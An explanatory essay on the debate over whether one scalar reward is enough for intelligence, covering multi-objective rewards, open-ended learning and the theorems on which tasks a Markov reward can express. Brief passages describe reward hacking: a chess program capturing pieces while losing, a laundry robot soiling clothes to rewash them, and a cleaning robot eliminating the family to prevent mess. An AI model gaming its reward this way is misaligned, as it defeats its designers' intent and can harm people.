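# Whether a single reward signal is enough for intelligence, and what several criteria do for open-ended learning

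## Rewards, goals and open-ended learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical score for the result, called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Researchers have used the method to train programs that play Go and chess, robot arms that grasp objects, and language models.

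Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), at the AI company DeepMind, proposed in *Reward is enough* that pursuing a single reward could give rise to intelligence in general. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* that an intelligent agent has to weigh several conflicting objectives, which one number represents poorly. The disagreement is partly about evidence and partly due to the phrase "one reward", which can refer to what a designer wants, what a learner receives, or what goes on inside the learner.

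### The agent, its environment and the return

At each time step, the agent receives an observation and picks an action. The environment, which is everything outside the agent, responds one step later with a new observation and a reward. For a robot that cleans a kitchen, the observations might be camera images and a battery reading, the actions might be motor commands, and the reward might be a number measuring how much cleaner the counters have become.

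In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their standard textbook (2018), Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto treat anything the agent cannot change at will as part of the environment. The environment therefore includes a robot's arm and motors, as well as the computation of the reward, even if a chip inside the robot performs it. Because the reward defines the task, an agent that could set its own reward at will would have no task left.

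The agent learns to maximise the return, which is the total of the rewards still to come. Designers usually count later rewards for less. They multiply each one by a power of the discount rate γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, so that the return at the start of a run is

G₀ = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …

Suppose γ is 0.9 and the robot spends three steps scrubbing a burnt pan. The first step uses energy for no visible gain and gives a reward of −1, the second gives 0, and the third gets the pan clean and gives +10. The return is −1 + (0.9 × 0) + (0.81 × 10) = 7.1. Working backwards is often easier, because the return at any step equals the next reward plus γ times the return from the step after it. The return is then 10 from the last step, 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 from the second, and −1 + 0.9 × 9 = 7.1 from the first.

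If the alternative is to put away a cup for an immediate +2 and then stop, the pan is the better choice. But with γ at 0.5, the pan has a return of only −1 + 0.25 × 10 = 1.5, so the cup is better. The discount rate therefore helps determine what the agent aims at. It also keeps the sum finite when a task never ends. For example, a reward of 1 at every step forever has a return of 10 when γ is 0.9.

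A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose its actions. It gives a probability for each available action in each state, where the state summarizes whatever in the past still matters for the future. Because the policy and the environment both involve chance, the agent's objective is the expected return, which is the average return over possible runs, weighted by their probability. In this framework, learning means changing the policy in response to experience.

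Sutton and Barto warn designers to reward the result they want, not their ideas about how to achieve it. A chess program that earns points for capturing pieces may find ways to capture them even if it loses the game. Researchers now call it reward hacking when an agent scores well on the reward in a way its designer did not want.

Many results also depend on whether a reward is Markov, meaning that it depends only on the current state and action. Rewarding the robot when the counter is clean now meets this condition. If the robot is rewarded on Sunday only when the counter was clean every evening that week, the reward depends on earlier evenings and isn't Markov unless the state includes a running count of clean evenings.

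### One number or a list

In the standard framework, states and actions can be long lists of numbers, but the reward is always a single number, called a scalar reward. A vector reward is a list with one number for each objective. *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets out the formal difference, which is small. The reward function returns *d* numbers instead of one, and the rest of the problem definition stays the same. A scalar reward is the case where *d* is 1.

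Suppose the robot's owner judges it on cleanliness, safety and energy use. A fast wipe of the counter scores +4 for cleanliness, −1 for safety because it pushes a knife towards the edge, and −2 for energy, so its vector reward is (4, −1, −2). Standing still scores (0, 0, 0).

Choosing between the two means comparing their lists. Scalarisation turns each list into one number, for example by a weighted sum. With weights of 1, 3 and 0.5, the wipe scores 4 − 3 − 1 = 0, the same as standing still. If the weight on safety drops from 3 to 1, the wipe scores 2 and wins. A lexicographic order instead ranks the objectives and uses a lower one only to break ties on a higher one. With safety at the top, standing still wins however dirty the counter is.

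Two policies can be ranked without weights when one is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no available policy does better on one objective without doing worse on another. If wiping and standing still are the only options, both are Pareto-optimal.

### Two hypotheses about reward

Sutton's reward hypothesis is that every goal can be restated as maximising the expected sum of a scalar reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) traces it to 2004. The reward-is-enough hypothesis of Silver and colleagues is that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximise reward. Sutton also co-authored *Reward is enough*, and readers easily confuse the two hypotheses, but a footnote in the paper distinguishes them.

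The reward hypothesis concerns which goals a designer can write down as a reward. The reward-is-enough hypothesis takes some reward as given and concerns what an agent must become good at to collect a lot of it. Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that earns +1 for every round pebble it picks up. To do this well, it might have to understand tides, drive vehicles, persuade people to help, and eventually build a corporation that collects pebbles. Someone could find that plausible and still think that certain goals may not be expressible as a reward. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) gives the example of values such as happiness and justice, which some philosophers hold to be incomparable. Someone could also accept that every goal has a matching reward but doubt that any learner would progress from picking up pebbles to building corporations.

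In their reward-is-enough hypothesis, Silver and colleagues claim that perception, language and planning would arise without any reward of their own, because a rich environment makes them useful for obtaining some other reward. They set aside the trivial version, in which a designer can always produce an ability by rewarding it directly, such as with a reward for each correctly identified object.

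The two ideas are linked by the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Bowling and colleagues observe that if this definition is right and every goal is a reward to maximise, then solving reinforcement learning would be sufficient for building AI. That argument needs a method that can maximise any reward, whereas the reward-is-enough hypothesis needs only one reward, provided the environment is complex enough. Bowling and colleagues also worked out the exact conditions under which the reward hypothesis holds.

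### Goal, feedback and internal signals

A system can have one number or several in each of three places: the goal, the feedback and the internal signals. The count in one place does not determine the count in another. The goal is what the agent wants or, more often with machines, what its designer wants. The feedback is what reaches the learner as it acts, including the reward. The internal signals are quantities that the learner computes and uses to adjust its behaviour.

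A learner with a single goal and a single reward may still use dozens of signals internally. For example, a robot's owner may want only a clean kitchen, and the robot may receive only a cleanliness score. Most methods estimate the return that each state is likely to lead to, and use errors in those estimates as learning signals. The robot might also predict its next camera image, the risk of a collision and the drain on its battery, since a robot that breaks plates or runs out of power cleans less. Silver and colleagues allow an agent to use extra signals from its experience, and allow its internal reward to differ from the design goal as long as it serves that goal. Vamplew and colleagues treat it as a separate question whether an agent might derive a vector reward internally from one overall scalar.

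If the owner judges cleanliness, safety and energy use, and an engineer adds up the three weighted scores before they reach the robot, the goal has three criteria but the reward is one number. With the weights of 1, 3 and 0.5, a dangerous wipe and standing still both produce a reward of 0, so the robot can't distinguish them by reward alone. It may still be able to distinguish them if its camera shows the knife near the edge. The engineer could instead send the three scores separately and let the robot combine them only when it chooses an action.

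Some training set-ups for language models fall between these cases. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) describes one in which a language model checks each output against a rubric of separate requirements, and a series of gates converts the result into a single scalar reward. The environment also returns a diagnosis that links each detected failure to the part of the output where it occurred, so the feedback contains more information than the reward alone.

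Intrinsic reward is reward that the agent computes internally, for instance for novelty or surprise, such as a bonus of 0.5 whenever the robot opens a cupboard for the first time. "Internally" means inside the whole robot. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, treats the learner as one component of an animal or machine and places the critic, the part that computes reward, elsewhere in the same body. This is consistent with the textbook rule that reward comes from outside the agent, if "agent" means the learner alone. It also means that all reward signals arise within the organism, and Barto concludes that extrinsic and intrinsic reward lie on a continuum with no clear line between them. Adding an intrinsic reward need not give the learner a second signal. If the designers add the cupboard bonus to the cleaning score, the learner still receives one number.

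### Learning without a final task

Much of reinforcement learning treats learning as a search that ends. For example, an agent plays a board game many times until it reaches its best play, and can then stop learning. Abel and colleagues count this view among the field's unexamined assumptions and recommend also studying learning as continual adaptation. In open-ended learning, the learner must also keep producing new skills or solutions, with no final task.

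Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, call a process open-ended for a given observer if, at any moment, it will later produce something new to that observer. This separates open-ended learning from continual learning. A robot that switches forever between a summer routine and a winter routine may never settle on one policy, yet it produces nothing new. Sigaud and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is broad. An agent that sets itself the goal of counting to 10, then to 11, then to 12 qualifies if the observer considers each number new.

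A stricter test comes from Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, who require the output to be both novel and learnable. Their observer watches a sequence of items, which could be designs, policies or skills, and tries to predict later ones. Write ℓ(t, T) for the observer's error in predicting item T after seeing the items up to time t, and E for the average over chance. Then the two conditions are:

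- Novelty: for any t and any later T, there is a still later T′ with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. Something harder to predict is always on the way.
- Learnability: whenever t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]. Seeing more of the history makes any given later item easier to predict.

A television showing random static fails the novelty criterion, because an observer who has learned the statistics of the static has nothing more to learn. If someone keeps switching the television to arbitrary new kinds of noise, it fails the learnability criterion, because past channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

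Practical systems can meet the test for a while and then stop meeting it. Hughes and colleagues discuss AdA, an agent that DeepMind trained in a simulated world with 25 billion possible task variants. It kept acquiring new abilities for about a month of training before the novelty began to level off. They attribute this to the limited richness of the tasks and the size of the agent's network. Neither definition of open-endedness includes reward, so experiments have to determine how many criteria an open-ended learner needs.

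### Metacognitive feedback

Metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking or learning. Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning*, describe it as two layers, a lower one that learns and an upper one that monitors, evaluates and regulates the learning. In their example, an athlete taking up a new sport works out that their endurance is fine but their agility is weak, plans drills accordingly, tracks their pass success rate and recognises when practising alone has stopped helping.

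Metacognitive feedback is feedback from the upper layer that changes which criteria count, or how much. Suppose the robot's success at stacking plates rose from 40 to 70 per cent last week and from 70 to 71 per cent this week. Its learning progress, the rate at which its performance is changing, is now close to zero. A monitoring process could respond by moving practice to glassware and, because glass breaks, doubling the weight on safety. A cupboard bonus under a fixed formula is an intrinsic reward but not metacognitive feedback. It becomes part of a metacognitive process when another process monitors how the bonus affects learning and adjusts the bonus in response.

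Designers can run the upper layer themselves or fix it in advance as a schedule. Liu and van der Schaar call both extrinsic metacognition. They call it intrinsic when the agent makes these decisions during learning, even if people programmed it to. Many systems mix the two. For example, Voyager, a language-model agent that plays Minecraft, tracks its own skills and picks its next task, but its method of acquiring a skill never changes.

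The upper layer needs a standard for judging whether learning is going well. If that standard is one number, such as total cleanliness over a year, then all the changing criteria below it indirectly serve a single reward. Designers can also keep several standards in the upper layer, but then they face the problem of comparing lists again there.

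## The argument that one reward is enough for intelligence, and its critics

AI researchers have usually given each ability a goal of its own, such as labelling objects for perception or parsing sentences for language. Silver and colleagues propose replacing all of these with one goal, the maximisation of reward. Their reasoning has three steps:

1. In a rich environment, collecting a lot of reward takes many different abilities.
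2. An agent that maximises reward in that environment must therefore have those abilities.
3. So a single simple reward can give rise to all of them, and the choice of reward matters little.

The first example in "Reward is Enough" is a squirrel whose reward is satiation, defined as negative hunger. To keep hunger low, the squirrel has to recognise good nuts, handle them, choose where to bury them, remember the places, and bluff so that other squirrels don't steal them. A kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness, as judged by occasional human inspection, needs many of the same abilities. It also needs some language, because overhearing a conversation could help it predict the next mess, and some social skill, to encourage young children to make less mess.

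The example of a pebble-collecting agent supports the third step. To keep increasing its haul, the agent would eventually have to quarry stone and shape its own pebbles, even though rewarding pebble collection seems an unlikely way to produce intelligence.

Silver and colleagues think a single goal also explains more than separate goals do. It explains why an animal can tell crocodiles from logs, whereas a separate goal for object recognition just assumes the animal needs to. They also think abilities that develop to serve one goal already work together. Their small-scale example is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go from wins and losses.

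The three steps describe what a maximiser would be like but leave open whether anyone can build one. Silver and colleagues add the conjecture that a powerful agent that learns by trial and error in a complex environment will in practice become generally intelligent. They give no guarantee of sample efficiency, which is how little experience an agent needs in order to learn, and they accept that one can construct environments in which learning fails. They also accept that some knowledge has to be there from the start, since a newborn gazelle may have to run from a lion before it has had time to learn. They allow extra signals, including the agent's own predictions of what it will observe and the behaviour of other agents. "Enough" therefore means that the agent needs no second goal, though it may still need a lot of information besides the reward.

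Silver has since founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, on this approach. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the London start-up raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 and is committed to reaching superintelligence through reinforcement learning. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by Huang and Lin, two of its investors, describes the planned system as learning only from the consequences of its own actions, without pre-training or imitation. This plan is stricter than the 2021 conjecture, which allowed for built-in knowledge.

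### From maximising to doing well

The second step holds for an agent that reaches the maximum. V* is the highest expected return that any policy can achieve, and V₀ is the highest that a policy can achieve without some ability, such as language. If V₀ is lower than V*, every maximiser has language. But real agents only come close to the maximum. An agent whose return falls short of V* by ε is guaranteed to have language only if ε is smaller than V* − V₀, the amount that language adds to the highest achievable return.

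Suppose the best possible kitchen robot earns 100 points a week, the best robot without language earns 97, and the best robot without memory earns 60. A robot that earns 95 is very good at its job and must have memory, but it might lack language. A strong agent can lack an ability that adds little reward, and it can lack several at once if their combined value is small enough.

Silver and colleagues partly allow for this. They define a good agent as one that performs well, and they treat every agent as having limited memory and time to compute. If V* means the best return that such an agent can achieve, the second step is true again, but it is a weaker claim, because the best policy leaves out any ability that takes away more reward than it adds. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, gives the example of web-building spiders, which see poorly but sense touch and vibration very well.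 Some other spiders see very well, but good eyes take a lot of resources to maintain, and an animal that waits in a web has less use for them.

Glukhov, an AI researcher at the bank JPMorgan, argues that such trade-offs rule out a single reward, because the benefits and drawbacks of different senses have no common unit. That seems too strong. If the reward is survival, both affect it, and a bounded agent maximising it could also end up with poor eyes. The spider is better evidence that not every agent in a rich environment will develop every ability.

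Sutton, one of the 2021 paper's four authors, has since treated approximation as the normal case. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he and Khurram Javed put forward a "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent has to keep updating its approximations. On that view, no agent reaches the maximum reward, and the case for the paper rests on its conjecture about what happens in practice.

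The hypothesis also bears on the first step, because it suggests that simulators are unlikely to be rich enough environments. Slides on the paper from a 2025 McGill University course describe the natural world as rich enough, some simulated worlds as possibly rich enough, and most environments in reinforcement-learning research as definitely not. Huang and Lin write that Silver's agent will learn "in a world built to teach it". If that means a simulator, two of the paper's authors now disagree about where such an agent should learn.

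Glukhov also rejects the claim that a robot maximising cleanliness must acquire the listed abilities. The robot could instead destroy the utensils and get rid of the pets, the children and their parents, so that nothing was left to make a mess. Silver and colleagues could answer that such a robot would need considerable intelligence of another kind. Even so, predicting which abilities a reward will produce requires knowing the easiest way to earn it.

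Sometimes the easiest way to earn reward takes hardly any ability. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, imagines a laundry robot that earns reward by cleaning dirty clothes, and so deliberately soils clean ones to wash them again. The pebble reward has the same flaw if the agent can earn it twice by putting a pebble down and picking it up again. The third step therefore also requires that the environment contain no such easy loop. A more complex environment doesn't guarantee that, since it may contain more loops as well as more uses for intelligence.

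### Whether the claim is empty

Herbert Roitblat, in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), objects that the argument is circular because it defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, measures success by reward, and then explains intelligence by reward maximisation. He compares this to the candidate in a Molière play who explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

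A related worry is that any behaviour maximises some reward. For any rule that picks one action in each state, we can define a reward of 1 when the agent follows the rule and 0 otherwise. Following the rule is then optimal, because no policy can earn more than 1 per step, even if the rule makes a robot drive into a wall repeatedly. If the hypothesis meant only that some reward fits each behaviour, it would be true of any behaviour and so would not explain intelligence.

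Roitblat finds the same fault in the behaviourism of B. F. Skinner, and borrows an objection from the linguist Noam Chomsky. When someone looks at a painting and says "Dutch", Skinner has to assume that the person was rewarded in the past for saying that word when some feature of the painting was present. But the person could just as easily have called the painting hideous or suggested lunch, and Skinner would have made the same assumption about that response.

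Silver and colleagues avoid this by excluding rewards that someone chose in order to produce the ability. That answers the charge for artificial agents. An experimenter can fix the pebble reward first, train the agent, and only then check whether it follows spoken instructions. Because language and perception can be defined without mentioning reward, the agent could pass or fail this test.

This test can't easily refute the hypothesis, though, because a defender can blame the agent's failure on a poor environment or a weak learner. Silver and colleagues also acknowledge that a good agent may need algorithms no one has discovered yet. A single failure would therefore be weak evidence against the hypothesis, but the evidence would grow stronger if better learners in richer environments kept failing.

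The answer works less well for animals, because nobody knows what a squirrel's reward is. Silver and colleagues suggest satiation, survival time, avoidance of pain and reproductive success, and with so many candidates it is easy to find one that fits a given ability. Some abilities may also be by-products. Roitblat cites the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin, who pointed to the spandrels of St Mark's in Venice, the roughly triangular spaces between its arches. They are richly decorated, but they exist only because the architect chose arches.

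Another of their examples suggests that an explanation by purpose can be tested and found wrong if it names the purpose precisely. One theory held that Aztec human sacrifice was a solution to a shortage of meat. But the people who ate the victims were privileged and already had enough food, which counts heavily against the theory. "The squirrel buries nuts to reduce hunger" is also precise enough to test, unlike "the squirrel maximises its reward".

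### Where new behaviour comes from

Roitblat's other main objection is that rewards can select among alternatives but cannot create them. A mouse in a cave, for example, doesn't learn to fly and navigate by sonar like a bat. Evolution gets its alternatives from mutation and genetic recombination. Roitblat argues that in AI, the program's designers supply them. AlphaZero's designers gave it the rules, the board position as input and a way to search through possible moves, so it didn't have to learn that it was playing a game.

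"Reward is enough" (2021) doesn't claim that learning starts from nothing, as its gazelle example shows. How much the designers supply depends on how basic the agent's actions are. An agent whose actions are single keystrokes can in principle write any text, so a reward for good texts selects among sequences that no designer listed. Roitblat's point still holds in a narrower form, because a reward can score an attempt only after something else has produced it. If none of an agent's early attempts earn anything, the reward gives it nothing to learn from, which is the problem of sample efficiency again.

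Glukhov makes a similar distinction between optimising and inventing, using two ways to send a message over a noisy line. The simple way is to send N copies. If each copy goes wrong with probability f, the chance that all of them fail is roughly fᴺ, while the cost rises in proportion to N. With f at 0.1, three copies cut the risk to about 0.001 at three times the cost. The agent can look for the N that maximises

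−αfᴺ − βN

where α is the weight on errors and β is the cost of a copy. The other way is a block code, which attaches a short summary of the data, such as a checksum, from which the receiver can repair some errors at little extra cost. Glukhov argues that an agent optimising a single reward could never recreate block codes.

That is right for an agent that can only choose N, since no value of N is a block code. But a code is a procedure, and an agent that can write procedures can be given a single score for how reliable and short their messages are. The obstacle is the range of things the agent can try and how it searches them, and splitting the score into separate numbers for errors and length wouldn't remove it.

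### One objective as the special case

Vamplew and colleagues accept part of the 2021 hypothesis. They agree that a scalar reward could produce knowledge, learning, imitation and the basic use of language. They mainly disagree about which problem is the general one.

Silver and colleagues prefer to study how to maximise one cumulative reward in any environment. They argue that a solution to this general problem also covers special cases, including learning with multiple objectives, while a solution to a specialised problem usually doesn't generalise. Vamplew and colleagues argue that learning with multiple rewards is the more general problem. A scalar reward is a list of length 1, so a method that handles lists of any length also handles one reward, but a method built for one reward may not handle several.

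This is correct as a statement about the formalism. Silver and colleagues can still say that a designer may combine several objectives into one reward before the agent sees it, although the usual method, a weighted sum, misses some of the possible compromises. Silver and colleagues generalise over environments and goals, while their critics generalise over the form of the feedback. Neither kind of generality shows what intelligence requires. An agent with several objectives also still needs a rule for choosing between lists. If the rule assigns a number to each list, the agent is maximising one number after all, though perhaps not one that a designer could give step by step as reward.

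Vamplew and colleagues also argue that weighing conflicting objectives is a central part of intelligence. Animals have to balance drives such as hunger, thirst and the avoidance of pain. Vamplew and colleagues think sophisticated uses of language, such as persuading a coworker while keeping their trust, are far more likely to come from an agent with several objectives.

However, two aims can conflict even when both serve the same reward. Suppose the pebble collector could gain 5 pebbles today by lying to a helper, who would then bring 2 fewer pebbles a week for ten weeks. If later pebbles count as much as today's, lying leaves the agent 15 pebbles worse off, so it has a reason to be honest. It has no such reason with a stranger it will never meet again, so a designer who cares about honesty there has to add it to the reward or list it as a separate objective. Conflict alone is therefore weak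 evidence for vector rewards. Better evidence comes from things that matter even when they never affect the main reward.

### When priorities change

Vamplew and colleagues make the more practical argument that an agent receiving a vector reward can adapt almost immediately when its priorities change. While it follows the best policy for its current goal, it can also learn how well other policies perform on each objective.

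Suppose a kitchen robot has three evening routines and has learned the average cleanliness and energy use of each. Its owner gives cleanliness a weight of 1 and each unit of energy a penalty of 0.5. Then the price of electricity triples, and the owner raises the penalty to 1.5.

| Routine | Cleanliness | Energy used | Total before | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep clean | 10 | 8 | 6 | −2 |
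| Quick wipe | 6 | 3 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| No cleaning | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot that stored both columns recalculates the totals and switches to the quick wipe the same evening. A robot that received only the totals has stored 6, 4.5 and 0, and can't work out the new totals from these because 4.5 could come from a lot of cleaning with high energy use or a little cleaning with none.

The second robot has to relearn from experience. If it always picks the routine with the highest estimate, then moves that estimate a tenth of the way towards the score it received, it will do eight more deep cleans before giving them up for good, the last on the thirtieth evening after the change. The delay is longer if the scores are noisy or there are hundreds of routines.

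This advantage depends on someone telling the robot the new weights, and on the robot having learned about the quick wipe while it still preferred deep cleans. If a baby arrives and noise starts to matter, neither column helps, because the robot never recorded noise. A robot with a scalar reward could also adapt at once if its state included each evening's electricity price and it had trained under many different prices.

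Vamplew and colleagues suggest that an agent given one reward might also develop separate internal rewards of its own, and they cite evolution as a precedent. Selection for reproduction alone produced animals with several internal rewards, such as a taste for particular nutrients, that come long before any effect on offspring. Internal signals that predict the main reward could help artificial agents in the same way, by giving quicker feedback. In some experiments, splitting one reward into several related ones has helped an agent learn.

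Vamplew and colleagues still prefer to design the reward vector by hand. An agent that built its own would have to modify its internal structure, and it would still need a way to choose between vectors. They also expect designers to find it easier to specify several separate rewards than one number that covers everything. These are engineering arguments, and they do not refute Silver and colleagues' claim in principle.

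The kitchen example suggests when an agent trained on one reward could handle changing priorities. If the robot can see its electricity meter, it can predict energy use separately and learn over many evenings how much each unit reduces the reward. Without the meter, it can't work out the parts from the total alone. The robot also needs a reason to keep the parts separate. If the price of electricity never changes during training, a robot that stores only totals does just as well, so there is no reason to expect training to produce one that separates the parts. One reward is therefore likely to produce an agent that handles changing priorities only if priorities change in its environment.

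### Goals in place of rewards

Glukhov argues more broadly that reinforcement learning is an incomplete framework for intelligence, however many rewards it has. He compares it with two earlier attempts to explain behaviour by incentives, behaviourism and the economist's model of people as maximisers of wealth. He argues that a typical innovator can expect little or no personal gain, because most of the benefit goes to the rest of society. Counting a sense of calling as part of the innovator's reward would not solve the problem, because a reward defined to include every motive doesn't explain any of them.

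Glukhov suggests describing an agent by its beliefs, desires and intentions instead. For example, a driver who must get from Palo Alto to San Francisco by 17:00 imagines taking each of two highways, picks one and sets off. Much of this already fits reinforcement learning, since some agents learn a model of the world and plan with it, and arriving on time can earn a reward of 1. Commitment fits less easily. Glukhov observes that people stick to marriages, friendships and failing businesses even when the rewards so far give them reason to leave, whereas a reward maximiser drops a plan once another has a higher expected return. Keeping promises can bring more reward in the long run, but this seems unlikely to explain every case.

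Some restatements of the argument keep the role of goals but tie them less closely to reward. The McGill slides present the 2021 paper as a thought experiment and add under its title, "Maybe better: Interaction + Goals are enough". This wording gives interaction with the environment the same weight as goals and leaves out the single numerical reward. It is hardly a retraction, since the same slides describe rewards as a flexible way to represent goals.

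Chen rates reward maximisation among the best definitions of intelligence for simplicity but poor for comparing people with machines. A person playing a puzzle game may care more about enjoyment than about the score, so comparing their score with a machine's isn't a fair test. Chen also objects that the definition favours greedy agents over a child who waits for a second marshmallow. This objection overlooks the return, which counts later rewards. If the wait is one step, two marshmallows later give a higher return than one now whenever the discount rate is above 0.5.

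Chen defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future and benefit from the predictions. Silver and colleagues had rejected prediction on its own because it doesn't tell an agent how to act. The second half of Chen's definition addresses that problem by adding something close to reward.

*Intelligence as Trajectory-Dominant Pareto Optimization* (Truong and Truong, 2026) restates intelligence as a multi-objective problem, totalling each of several costs separately over an agent's whole course of action. It describes "Pareto traps", in which no small change is an improvement and the agent can reach a much better course only by doing worse on some objective for a while. A robot that washes dishes slowly but safely might have to break a few plates to learn a faster method. The work is conceptual, with only a toy model. It also suggests a drawback of vectors, because an agent that refuses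 any loss on any objective has more ways to get stuck than one that can offset a loss on one objective with a gain on another. To define how far a trapped agent can develop, Truong and Truong convert the list of costs back into one number.

The psychologist Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, suggests that the search for a single objective may itself be the mistake, and that human-like intelligence may lie in the ability to create new objectives. In his model, an upper level picks a goal and a lower level earns 1 for being in the goal state. The upper level favours goals that promise pleasant surprises. At each step, the surprise is

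δ = R + γV̂(s′) − V̂(s)

where R is the reward, V̂ is the agent's estimate of future reward, s is the current state and s′ is the next one. When the agent adds up its discounted surprises while holding its estimates fixed, the intermediate estimates cancel. The expected total is V − V̂, the value it can actually achieve minus the value it had estimated.

Suppose a robot estimates the value of trying to fold napkins at 0.2 but could achieve 0.7. That goal scores 0.5, the difference. Stacking plates scores 0 because the robot has mastered it and correctly values it at 0.9. An impossible goal that it correctly values at 0 also scores 0. The robot therefore works on napkins until its estimate matches what it can achieve, and then moves on. It also gains nothing lasting by declaring every state rewarding, because its estimates would soon rise to match.

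Gershman concedes that one can rewrite any such two-level system as a single ordinary decision problem by adding the agent's internal state to the state of the environment. He argues for keeping the levels apart partly on computational grounds, because once the agent has fixed a goal, it can search for a policy in a much smaller space.

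## Theorems on which goals a single reward can express

A theorem can show whether some reward ranks an agent's possible behaviours in the same order as a goal does, but not whether an agent would learn anything from that reward. These theorems therefore bear on Sutton's reward hypothesis but have little relevance to the reward-is-enough hypothesis.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind, and a learner, Bob, who maximises whatever reward she gives him. They ask whether Alice can always find a Markov reward that conveys her task, and leave the reward's effect on Bob's learning for later work. They assume that the environment has finitely many states and actions and a fixed discount rate, and that Bob's policy is deterministic, meaning he always takes the same action in a given state.

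### Three definitions of a task

We could define a task by its best policy, but that leaves out a lot. In a small grid with a goal square and a fire, "reach the goal quickly" doesn't distinguish walking into the fire from standing still, since both fail. Abel and colleagues use three richer definitions:

- **A set of acceptable policies.** Alice sorts all policies into good and bad. A reward expresses the task if every good policy has the highest achievable expected return from the starting state and every bad policy has a lower one.
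- **An ordering of policies.** Alice can rank some policies as excellent, some as tolerable and some as terrible, and leave others unranked. The expected returns must match her ranking.
- **An ordering of trajectories.** A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in a single run. Alice might rank runs that clean the whole kitchen within thirty steps above runs that clean only the counter within twenty.

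For each definition, Abel and colleagues prove that no Markov reward works for some combinations of task and environment. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) restates the first result as if every environment had such a task, which is too strong. An environment with one state and two actions has only three possible sets of acceptable policies (the first action, the second, or both), and a reward can express each of them.

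### The simplest failure

Suppose a kitchen robot has a red cloth and a blue cloth, and alternates between wiping the counter and wiping the floor. Its state is just the surface in front of it. For hygiene, the owner wants it to use different cloths on the two surfaces, but doesn't care which cloth goes where. Of the four deterministic policies, red–blue (red on the counter, blue on the floor) and blue–red are acceptable, while red–red and blue–blue are not.

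If a Markov reward makes both acceptable policies, red–blue and blue–red, optimal, then both cloths are optimal choices at the counter, because each is used there by an optimal policy. The same is true on the floor. A policy that makes an optimal choice in every state is itself optimal, so red–red and blue–blue are optimal too. Therefore, no Markov reward can make only the two acceptable policies optimal.

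It doesn't help to ask only that each good policy beat each bad one. Write c for the reward at the counter and f for the reward on the floor, with a subscript for the cloth. Starting at the counter, red–blue has a return of

(c_red + γf_blue) / (1 − γ²)

and the other three have the same form. The returns of red–blue and blue–red add up to the same total as those of red–red and blue–blue, because each pair uses each cloth once on each surface. The good policies therefore can't both beat the bad ones. If the owner gives 1 point for red on the counter and 1 for blue on the floor, red–blue earns 2 points a round, but blue–red earns 0 and the two unhygienic policies earn 1 each.

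Abel and colleagues show that no single reward can express this task, whatever the discount rate and however the actions move the agent between the two states. A similar task is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where the state is only the agent's position. Any of the four directions is acceptable, but the right choice in one square depends on the choice in the others.

The looser standard does sometimes help. Suppose the blue cloth is wearing out, and the owner only rules out using it on both surfaces. No reward can make the other three policies equal and blue–blue worse, because if those three tie, switching from red to blue on either surface doesn't change the reward, and blue–blue must tie with them too. But a reward of 1 point for each use of red gives red–red 2 points a round, the two mixed policies 1, and blue–blue 0, so every good policy beats the bad one.

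If the robot never enters the cellar, no reward can distinguish two policies that differ only in what the robot would do there, because their returns are identical. This other kind of failure is less troubling, since an owner who prefers one of the policies cares about behavior that will never occur.

Abel and colleagues estimated how common inexpressible tasks are by drawing 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets were inexpressible, and the share grew as the acceptable policies became more different from one another. The failures therefore aren't confined to contrived examples, but people don't choose goals by picking policies at random, so the results are weak evidence of how often a designer would run into an inexpressible task.

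### An algorithm that decides

Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds a suitable reward or correctly reports that none exists. It first calculates how often each policy takes each action in each state, counting later visits for less:

ρ(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

A policy's expected return is then the sum of R(s, a) × ρ(s, a) over all states and actions. Because the ρ values are fixed, each requirement that one policy beat another becomes a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. Linear programming, a standard method for solving such systems, finds the rewards that satisfy every inequality by the largest possible margin. If that margin is zero, no reward expresses the task.

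For a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm needs to compare the good policies only with their neighbours, the bad policies that differ from a good one in a single state. This works because an agent can always turn a non-optimal policy into an optimal one through a series of single-state improvements. Every such path from a bad policy passes through a neighbour, so if the good policies beat all the neighbours, they also beat every other bad policy.

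The running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, but the problem can be large. With 10 states and 3 actions, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 deterministic policies, and Alice may have to rank them all. The algorithm also requires that rewards can be any real number. If only a few values are allowed, such as 0 and 1, deciding whether a reward matches an ordering of policies becomes NP-hard, meaning no polynomial-time method is known.

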